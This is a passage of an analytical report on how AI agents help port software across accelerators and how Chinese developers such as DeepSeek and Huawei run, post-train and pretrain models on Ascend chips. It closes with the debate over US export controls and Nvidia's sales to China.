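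Agents do much better when they have reference material and can compile, test and correct their own code. Huawei's CAKE system gives existing language models a library of lessons from earlier attempts. By October 2026, its kernels for 53 Ascend operations, including attention, had passed all 1,060 standard tests and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones, and ran 1.33 times as fast as the baseline on average. Huawei designed both the system and the benchmark. It also counted the best result for each operation over several versions, so a typical single attempt would probably do worse.

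One of CAKE's kernels shows the agents' remaining limitations. Over 20 rounds and about 1,000 calls to a language model, the system cut the kernel's running time by 47%, but the kernel still took 12.6 times the theoretical minimum on average. The first version submitted for grading failed 12 of 20 tests. The agents had developed it on an Ascend 910B, but the grading machine used a closely related 910C with fewer cores, so the host program and the kernel used different data layouts. The system fixed the fault in the final round.

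*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of six platforms: Nvidia, the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed vendors. The agent Claude Code, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, wrote correct Triton kernels for 83% to 96% of 110 PyTorch operations on every platform. It took about five minutes per operation on Nvidia and up to ten elsewhere. Its kernels ran at 80% to 89% of the speed of the existing ones on five platforms, but at only 18% on one of the unnamed platforms. If attention took a fifth of a model's running time and its kernel slowed down that much, the whole model would take nearly twice as long to run.

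Some agents were much less portable. AutoKernel, an agent built specially for this work, fell from 87% correct on Nvidia to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX with the same language model. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of 50 operations from the vLLM serving engine, even on Nvidia. The failures included kernels for expert routing and for a form of attention that serving engines rely on. CAKE's later success with attention suggests that agents can handle such kernels when engineers build a system around one family of chips.

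Meta uses agents to write kernels for its advertising models, not just for benchmarks. *KernelEvolve* reports that the agents cut development time from weeks to hours and produced correct kernels for 160 operations on Nvidia, AMD and Meta's own chips. The language models' training data included no code for Meta's chip, so engineers gave the agents its documentation. A shortage of public code is therefore less of an obstacle for a company that knows its own chip well, as Huawei does.

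AI agents are clearly making kernels cheaper to write, and newer models have since overtaken those tested in mid-2026. The savings on a whole port are less certain because these studies mostly tested single operations, and none measured how well agents fix communication or find faults in a training run across thousands of chips.

### US developers that use other chips

Google trains and serves Gemini on TPUs, as Basile and colleagues confirm. This shows that a company can build a frontier model without relying on Nvidia's chips, but it is weak evidence of how much work it takes to port a model, because Google has developed its chips, compiler and models together for years.

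Claude is better evidence of portability. Anthropic (2026) stated in April that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and matches each job to the most suitable chip. It had described the same strategy the previous October in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. The company has ordered several gigawatts of additional TPU capacity, which it expects to start using in 2027, while Amazon remains its main training partner. Anthropic has not said how many engineers it needs to support three kinds of chip, or which models it trained on which chips.

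OpenAI has moved later and mainly for inference. In June 2026 it presented Jalapeño, the inference chip it designed with Broadcom, and said the project had gone from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026) reports that the chips were in use by October. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity based on AMD's MI455X chips over six years. None of these announcements shows that OpenAI has trained a frontier model without Nvidia.

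### What portability does to control

Portable software most directly weakens a control that binds only one vendor, because a developer with code like Anthropic's could switch to another with little delay. It has less effect on export rules based on TPP, because a Chinese developer who has ported a model to TPUs still needs a licence to import the chips.

Moving to Ascend avoids the licence, but Huawei has to make enough chips. Anthropic reportedly wants a million TPUs, equivalent to roughly 2.5 million H100s. At its shipping rate in the last quarter of 2025, Huawei would need nearly five years to supply that much compute, even if it had no other customers and porting took no work. A ban on Nvidia's chips can still limit a developer whose software runs well on Ascend.

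Better software gets more compute from the same chips. If Huawei raised its utilisation in large training runs from 30% to 40%, it would gain a third more compute, and export controls on hardware could not prevent this. AI-written kernels make such gains more likely, but even the gain from doubling utilisation to 60% would be small compared with the difference in supply, since Nvidia shipped 22 times as much compute as Huawei in that quarter.

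The controls will probably stop limiting inference sooner than training. A model can serve users from a small group of chips, while training can require engineers to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. A Chinese company with a fixed stock of Nvidia chips could move its inference to Ascend and keep the Nvidia chips for training. It would then have more compute for training without having imported anything.

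## Chinese models on Chinese chips

A claim that a Chinese model "runs on Huawei" can mean that Huawei chips were used for inference, post-training or pretraining. Inference is the easiest, because the weights stay fixed. In post-training, which refines a finished model, the chips also have to calculate corrections to the weights and share them. Pretraining, which builds a model from raw data, repeats those steps on a far larger scale. Chinese companies now routinely serve leading models from Huawei's Ascend chips. They have post-trained one very large model on them and pretrained several others, but DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models, has not yet shown that it can pretrain a model on them.

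### Inference

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. According to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), which draws on a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University, on 28 January Huawei's leaders ordered their cloud division to support DeepSeek. By 30 January the two companies had deployed and checked R1 and an older model, V3, on more than 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a data centre in Gui'an, in south-west China. The article does not say which Ascend chips they used or how fast the models ran.

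Huawei's engineers used DeepSeek's arrangement of its models on Nvidia hardware as a reference for their own. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a machine that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, describes how DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 GPUs. Groups of 32 GPUs processed the prompts and groups of 144 generated the answers, with the model's expert sub-networks spread across each group.

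DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion weights and a Flash version with 284 billion, and Chinese chips could run it on the first day. According to TrendForce, chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically taken months to support a new model. Three generations of Huawei's Ascend hardware supported both versions at launch, and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon published its own adaptation, based on the vLLM serving engine. By contrast, SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's own serving engines did not work well with V4 and that AMD's software struggled for the first couple of days. Huawei credited joint technical work with DeepSeek, so the launch-day support is weaker evidence of how quickly Ascend could run a model whose developer did not help.

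DeepSeek has since published the software it uses to serve its own customers. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, a serving framework for Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses to run a newer model, V4.1-Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950 (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says this system already carries large-scale user traffic, according to Chu in China's state-run Global Times (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). The article doesn't give the number of Ascend chips involved or their share of the traffic.

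Small models now become available on many Chinese chips at once. Chu reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseTime's model SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release.

### Post-training

In June 2026, a team from Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other Shenzhen research bodies said it had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. A social media post by the Shenzhen government gave the number of chips as "at least 1,000", according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The team updated every weight in the model, which takes much more memory and communication than the common shortcut of training a small add-on.

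The team's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), followed in July. It reports that with an existing open-source recipe, the chips achieved only 11.67% of their peak speed, and communication between chips took up 52% of the time they spent on kernels. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to split the model into many pieces that constantly exchanged results. They reduced this traffic by dividing the attention layers among fewer processors. They also kept some of the data structures used in training in the host computers' memory and fetched each part shortly before the chips needed it.

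An AI agent then rewrote the slowest kernels. It made one that took about 17% of computing time just over 1.2 times as fast. This kernel calculates the corrections for V4's sparse attention, a form of attention that considers only selected earlier tokens. A much simpler kernel, which rescales numbers between layers, became nearly 12 times as fast. The engineers also merged long chains of tiny operations into single kernels. Together these changes raised utilisation to 34.22%, not far below Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 on H100s. Ascend's software no longer looks very inefficient at this task, though the two models differ too much for a strict comparison.

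The training was modest. The team further trained the models on specialist documents in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and resource allocation, and then on about 10,000 worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team did not use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that developers rely on heavily for reasoning models. As evidence that training was stable, *SLAI T-Rex* reports that a run of the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors completed 800 steps without an error. That run covered at most 840 million tokens, whereas DeepSeek had pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, nearly 18,000 times as many.

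The number of chips is also uncertain. A 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so *SLAI T-Rex* probably counts each die as a processor. If the Shenzhen government did the same, its cluster had about 500 chips rather than 1,000. Even 1,000 chips at 34% utilisation would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

### Pretraining below the frontier

Zhipu, a Beijing company that the United States put on its trade blacklist in January 2025, released an image generator called GLM-Image a year later. It said it had done all the training on Ascend servers with Huawei's MindSpore framework, but did not say how many chips it used. The model has two parts, with 9 billion and 7 billion weights. Zhipu built the larger part from GLM-4-9B, a language model it had already trained, and its claim does not establish which chips it used for that earlier training. The claim also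 does not cover Zhipu's main language models. *SLAI T-Rex* lists GLM-5, a Zhipu model from 2026, among those whose post-training depends on Nvidia or Google infrastructure.

Huawei has gone much further with its own Pangu models. *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025) describes a language model with 135 billion weights, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual method, this comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a little over a quarter of the total for Llama 3.1. Software differences therefore did not stop Huawei from completing a pretraining run of this size.

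A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) described a sparse model, which uses only some of its 718 billion weights for each token. Huawei ran simulations to find a design that would suit Ascend chips, then trained the model on about 6,000 of them at 30% utilisation, in the run mentioned earlier. Huawei reported performance comparable to R1's.

Huawei designed the chips, trained the models and wrote the papers, and it has not published what the runs cost or how many attempts failed. Its engineers could also design each model to suit the chip, whereas an outside developer has to fit Ascend into its own plans. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for SemiAnalysis, that Huawei needs DeepSeek for this reason. They do not consider Huawei's Pangu team a frontier laboratory, so in their view Huawei has lacked one that could demonstrate what its chips can do.

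### Pretraining at the frontier

DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend for R2, the planned successor to R1. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper did not report how many chips were involved, and DeepSeek has not published an account of what went wrong.

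DeepSeek probably still used Nvidia chips to pretrain V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, refers to Nvidia's processor design and software libraries when describing the training kernels. It also reports that one method was validated on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but that method only coordinates the work of a model's expert sub-networks, and the reported speed gains, of 1.5 to 1.73 times in general use, were for inference. 东方财富网's article likewise describes Ascend's role in DeepSeek's models so far as mainly inference. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), however, presented the validation on both chips as a break with Chinese developers' reliance on CUDA for both training and inference.

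DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported the plan on 3 November 2026, citing several industry sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware. The reports give no number of chips, and "core" does not rule out Nvidia chips in some stages. The plan also depends on deliveries. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told investors he expected the first training chips from Huawei in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

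### A timeline of the lag behind Nvidia

The table compares each step on Chinese chips with an earlier, similar step on Nvidia chips. The dates refer to announcements or releases, because companies seldom say when they finished the work.

| Date | Step on Chinese chips | Nvidia counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Huawei serves DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 10 days |
| April 2025 | Huawei pretrains Pangu Ultra with over 10²⁵ operations | March 2023, GPT-4 | 2 years |
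| May 2025 | Huawei reports R1-level performance from Pangu Ultra MoE | January 2025, R1 | 4 months |
| August 2025 | Newspaper reports DeepSeek's failed training run | None | No result |
| January 2026 | Zhipu releases GLM-Image | No close match | Not measured |
| April 2026 | Ascend and Cambricon chips run V4 | Same day | None |
| 5 June 2026 | Huawei and partners announce post-training of V4-Pro | 25 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
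| 30 September 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its main kernel libraries for Ascend | February 2025 | 19 months |
| 1 December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its production code for the Ascend 950 | No close match | Not measured |
| 2027, if the plan holds | DeepSeek pretrains V5 | December 2024, V3 | 2 years or more |

The lag in inference has almost disappeared for models whose developers cooperate with Huawei, and the lag in post-training is already short, at six weeks. Nvidia users could begin reinforcement learning on V4 on 25 April, when LMSYS published software for it. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reports that Huawei also had a sample recipe for fine-tuning V4 on Ascend at launch, so the six weeks measure the time to a publicly reported run on the full Pro model. No date is available for reinforcement learning on Ascend at that scale.

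Estimates of how far pretraining on Chinese chips lags vary widely depending on the measure. Pangu Ultra was two years behind GPT-4 in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4. Measured by performance, Pangu Ultra MoE was only four months behind R1. However, DeepSeek had published R1's weights and methods, and following a known design is quicker than finding one, so the four-month gap doesn't show that Huawei could have matched R1 that quickly without DeepSeek's work.

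DeepSeek published the kernel libraries for Nvidia chips in early 2025 and released Ascend versions 19 months later. These libraries handle matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips, and developers need them for both training and inference. The delay better indicates how far behind the whole software stack was than the launch-day support for V4 does, because Huawei and DeepSeek prepared that support for a single family of models.

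### Does a successful port mean that controls are failing?

Porting a model to Chinese chips makes developers less dependent on CUDA, but it does not show that US export controls have stopped working. A chokepoint, as defined earlier, erodes only when others can match what its holder provides, which for accelerators includes quantity and cost as well as working software. Commentators nonetheless often conclude from news of a port that the controls no longer work. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst whom Chu quotes, took DeepSeek's December release as a sign that Chinese hardware could now fully replace restricted American chips.

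When DeepSeek launched V4, the software was ready before there were enough chips to meet demand. According to an article on 东方财富网, Ascend could run V4-Pro from the first day, but DeepSeek told customers that a shortage of high-end compute limited how much of the service it could offer. DeepSeek expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 machines in volume later in the year. How many chips Huawei can make depends largely on foundries and memory.

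Cost is harder to judge. DeepSeek says each Ascend 950 card serving V4.1-Flash earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. In October it put the figure at $38 an hour for each GPU, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If the October figure was for Nvidia's current chips and the two workloads were similar, an Ascend card does a little under half as much paid work as an Nvidia chip. The Ascend figure is for requests with an average input of 98,000 tokens, and a different mix of requests could change the ratio considerably. Calculating profit would also require the card's price and electricity use. An Ascend card that cost a third as much as a GPU could be the better buy, as long as DeepSeek had the space and power for twice as many.

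Some of the work credited to Chinese chips also began on other hardware. The Shenzhen team started from a V4-Pro that DeepSeek had already pretrained, almost certainly on Nvidia chips, and used V4-Flash to write much of its training data. Pretraining accounted for most of the compute used to make the finished model. If a government had kept DeepSeek from pretraining V4, the Shenzhen team would have had nothing to refine, however good its Ascend software was. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can do the remaining work on any chip that runs the model, and controls on new chips cannot reverse that.

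Reinforcement learning makes the division between chips less clear because much of the process is inference. The model generates attempts, and a separate step then updates its weights. DeepSeek reports that its method for coordinating expert sub-networks sped up this generation by up to 1.96 times. A company that used Ascend only to generate attempts could accurately say it had used Ascend in training, while still depending on Nvidia for the updates.

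### What repeated ports build up

Even if the first few ports have little effect on the amount of compute available, each may make the next one easier, which would be more worrying for the US government. The strongest evidence for this comes from DeepSeek's tools. Its engineers wrote most of V4's specialised kernels in TileLang, a programming language that isn't tied to one company's chips. In September 2026 DeepSeek published a version of TileLang for Ascend together with the kernel libraries, and Huawei made available low-level instructions that the TileLang developers needed. DeepSeek's next model can therefore start with kernels in a language that already compiles for both kinds of chip, though engineers will still have to tune the slow kernels by hand or with agents.

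DeepSeek can also design models that demand less of the hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that its method hides the traffic between experts behind computation if a chip has at least one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 teraflops of computing speed. A chip as fast as the 910C would need only about 120 gigabytes per second, far less than the 400 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 offered when US rules restricted link speed. This removes one reason to prefer Nvidia, but not the main one in training. On the Shenzhen team's Ascend machines, traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of communication time. The method does not address most of the rest, which came from splitting individual layers and successive stages of the model among processors.

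Huawei is reportedly also adapting its chips to the models. Two unnamed people told The Information that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*). *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the relationship as closer than usual for a customer and supplier. Neither company has said what DeepSeek asked for or which chips would include it. New features take time to reach production, so this work would mostly benefit models after V5.

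Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027. They call Huawei's software mature, whereas developers complained about it in 2024 and early 2025. The Shenzhen team's work supports Shan and Patel's view, because it raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22% within weeks or months, nearly tripling the useful work from the same chips, and other teams can reuse the methods.

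Such skills carry over only so far. The slowest kernel in the Shenzhen project was for a form of attention that DeepSeek had recently introduced, and the AI agent improved it by only about a fifth. Another new design could cause the same problem. Many of the Ascend 950 parts Huawei makes also fall short of the full specification, so it sells the chip in many versions with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. A kernel tuned for one version may run badly on another or give wrong results, like the kernel that failed when it moved from a 910B to a 910C. Most of the experience is still at Huawei and DeepSeek, though smaller companies can copy their published code.

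DeepSeek's V5 will be a much better test than another launch-day announcement. The strongest evidence would be a technical report stating that DeepSeek pretrained the model from scratch on Ascend chips, and giving the number of chips, training time, utilisation and number of restarts. If DeepSeek used Ascend for only some stages, or delayed the model as it reportedly did in 2025, access to Nvidia chips would still be limiting what it could train.

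## The argument for selling chips abroad to keep developers on CUDA

DeepSeek's growing reliance on Huawei is the outcome Nvidia had long warned Washington about. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that export controls do lasting damage because they drive foreign developers away from CUDA. The Trump administration adopted much of his reasoning when it loosened the controls in 2025 and early 2026. The argument rests on four premises:

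1. Developers write software for the chips they can buy or rent.
2. Once they have code, tools and experience for those chips, moving to others is slow and expensive.
3. Their dependence benefits the United States, because sales pay for research at American companies and Washington could later threaten to cut off the supply.
4. A ban sends the same customers to Huawei, whose chips and software improve with their money and their fault reports.

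On this argument, the United States should sell China chips good enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA, though not the best ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Huang told a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The White House made the same case for other countries in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called it "an unforced error" to leave foreign demand unmet, since those countries would turn to America's rivals.

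### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H20

The argument first changed policy towards countries other than China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained barred. Most other countries faced a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators. The administration wanted to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries and to stop chips from being diverted to China. Nvidia objected strongly. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. The agency said the rule would have held back American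 innovation and soured relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The administration reversed its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China within months. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after BIS imposed the restriction in April 2025. In July the government told the company it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Lutnick linked the change to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so the administration had in effect already used the chip as leverage.

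China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials began discouraging companies from ordering it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's televised remarks about making China dependent had insulted senior Chinese leaders and contributed to this response. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

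Beijing also gave domestic chips a protected market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

### The H200 under two governments' rules

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. The January 2026 rule put this into effect, with the performance limits, laboratory tests and 50% volume cap described earlier. To protect American customers, the rule also requires exporters to certify that their Chinese sales will not delay orders from the United States or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so what China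 can buy will fall further behind with each new generation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them on to China. The government collects a 25% tariff when they enter America, and the laboratory tests take place there. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

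American licences required companies to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told the same companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their foreign operations (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). BIS still presumes it will deny licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a buyer could not satisfy both governments. By May the United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

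Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. In July, officials reportedly told some companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. Most of the roughly 100,000 chips that each company could buy under its American licence still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

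About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval by early November, two unnamed people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

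Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for the whole stockpile, each H200 would have cost $4,000, but Chinese companies have been ordering a much weaker Nvidia card at a list price of nearly $12,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

### The critics' case

Critics of the sales mostly accept that developers get used to CUDA, but they deny that this is worth the compute China would gain. McGuire (2025) makes this case most fully in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, just after the H200 announcement.

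McGuire's central claim is that Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make rather than by demand. If Huawei already sells every chip it makes, blocking H200 sales leaves China with less compute because Huawei can't supply additional Ascends to replace them. Allowing the sales adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's output. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, which he considered a very generous assumption, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. He called Huawei's position "evidence that the controls are working".

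He estimated that three million H200s exported to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own chipmakers could supply in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. Chinese developers would benefit immediately, while any advantage to the United States from their continued use of CUDA would take years to arrive.

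Events since then support McGuire's argument about supply. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose by about 20% after DeepSeek released V4, because Huawei could not meet demand. But the exports he feared have not happened on anything like that scale, mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips out, with American safeguards playing little part.

A supply limit can also loosen over time. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and it is adding two factories of its own. Proponents can reasonably argue that each sale Nvidia loses helps pay for these factories. How much this money helps Huawei depends on whether the company and its suppliers can get the machines and memory they need, and other export controls restrict both.

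### Did the bans push buyers to Huawei?

Nvidia's position in China has weakened. Huang said it had about 95% of the market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. The market-research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chips at 34% in the first half of 2026, against 28% for Huawei. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in a year to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

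Huang has also said that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero", and Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huang's figure and IDC's could both be right if Huang meant only new sales of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had included, or whether they were top-end chips such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few of the chips it counted can have been H200s, given what Kessler told Congress. The rest were presumably weaker cards that need no licence, or restricted chips that came through unofficial channels.

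According to IDC's numbers, Huawei replaced only part of Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped at most about 270,000 more. Alibaba's chip division had 7% of the market and Cambricon 5%, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. The controls, or China's reaction to them, therefore created a market for a group of domestic designers.

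It is less clear that American bans caused the shift. China had subsidised its chip industry since 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chips. Nvidia's sales also did not recover when Washington lifted the bans on the H20 and then the H200. Beijing restricted the H200 too, although McGuire had called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better chip. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong holds more chips than Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, and each H200 is more powerful than Huawei's best, so leaving them there would be a large sacrifice if China were only bargaining. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a supporter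 of the sales, said much the same within days of the H200 decision.

Proponents can reply that the bans had already done their damage when Washington lifted them. Years of Chinese subsidies barely affected Nvidia while Alibaba and Tencent could buy the chips they wanted. Each restriction after 2022 gave private companies a commercial reason to want a second supplier, and gave Beijing an argument for making them use one. According to the Associated Press report, China had turned to promoting domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200, which supports this order of events.

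The bans probably sped up a change that Beijing wanted anyway, and renewed sales have not reversed it. This weakens the case for selling more chips to China now, even if the original controls were a mistake.

### Are Chinese developers still using CUDA?

The argument concerns which chips developers write software for, and Nvidia has lost less ground there than in sales. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, while Nvidia still led in training frontier models. Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

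Chinese companies also pay high prices to stay with Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer, banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Part of this premium is for faster hardware rather than for CUDA.

Chinese companies want Nvidia's products even when they can't get its best hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent recently ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters. The cards are weak enough to comply with US export rules, but they run CUDA. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers familiar with Nvidia's software, cards like these could largely achieve it without the United States selling H200s. Lutnick proposed something close to this. Beijing could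 still stop the deliveries.

DeepSeek is the most important exception. It gave Huawei early access to V4 so that engineers could prepare their software, but did not offer this to Nvidia or AMD. Developers around the world use DeepSeek's published models, and if more Chinese models work best on Ascend at first, customers outside China will have some reason to buy Huawei's chips. Huawei's CANN now reportedly has four million developers. That figure is a poor measure of how many can write a fast kernel or manage a large training run, and CUDA's user base is still much larger.

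Beijing's reported instructions for the H200 also separate training from inference. Beijing would let companies use Nvidia chips for training, where their existing software is hardest to replace, and push them towards Chinese chips for inference, where switching is easier.

### What has the United States gained?

At $2.4 billion a quarter, Nvidia's sales to China would come to less than $10 billion a year, about a fifth of the $50 billion market that Huang said American policy was handing to Huawei. The tariff would have raised roughly $600 million for the quarter if it applied to the full sale price. Nvidia has now voluntarily given up this revenue, and Kress told investors that the company's forecast includes none.

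Leverage is harder to measure. If Lutnick's account is right, Washington did obtain something for the H20 in the 2025 trade talks. But leverage depends on a believable threat to stop selling, and that threat gives buyers a reason to want their own supplier. A seller can use it once or twice before customers start to prepare for the next time. After the restrictions of April 2025, no Chinese company could safely assume that it would still be able to buy Nvidia's chips a year later.

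The policy's two aims are in tension. Locking in developers requires a generous and reliable supply of chips, but the January rule offers an ageing chip, limits the volume, puts American customers first and lets officials refuse any application. These conditions make sense as a way to protect America's lead in compute, but they also give Chinese developers a reason not to plan around Nvidia.

### Huawei outside China

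The argument for exports should be stronger in countries that have no chip industry to protect. A customer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia is free to choose its supplier, and might pick Huawei if Washington blocked it from buying Nvidia's chips.

In 2025 Huawei made little progress with such customers. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 Ascend-powered servers for a national AI system, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had offered an older chip, the 910B, in quantities in the low thousands to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had no confirmed deals. Washington planned to sell the Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that year, which McGuire calculated would equal half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. He also found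 no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China.

Part of the explanation may be legal. On the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also published guidance on Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies probably designed or made these chips with American software or equipment, so the foreign direct product rule covers them, and that nobody had obtained the necessary licence, so their production probably broke US law. US regulations forbid anyone, in any country, to buy, sell or use an item knowing that such a violation has occurred. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it.

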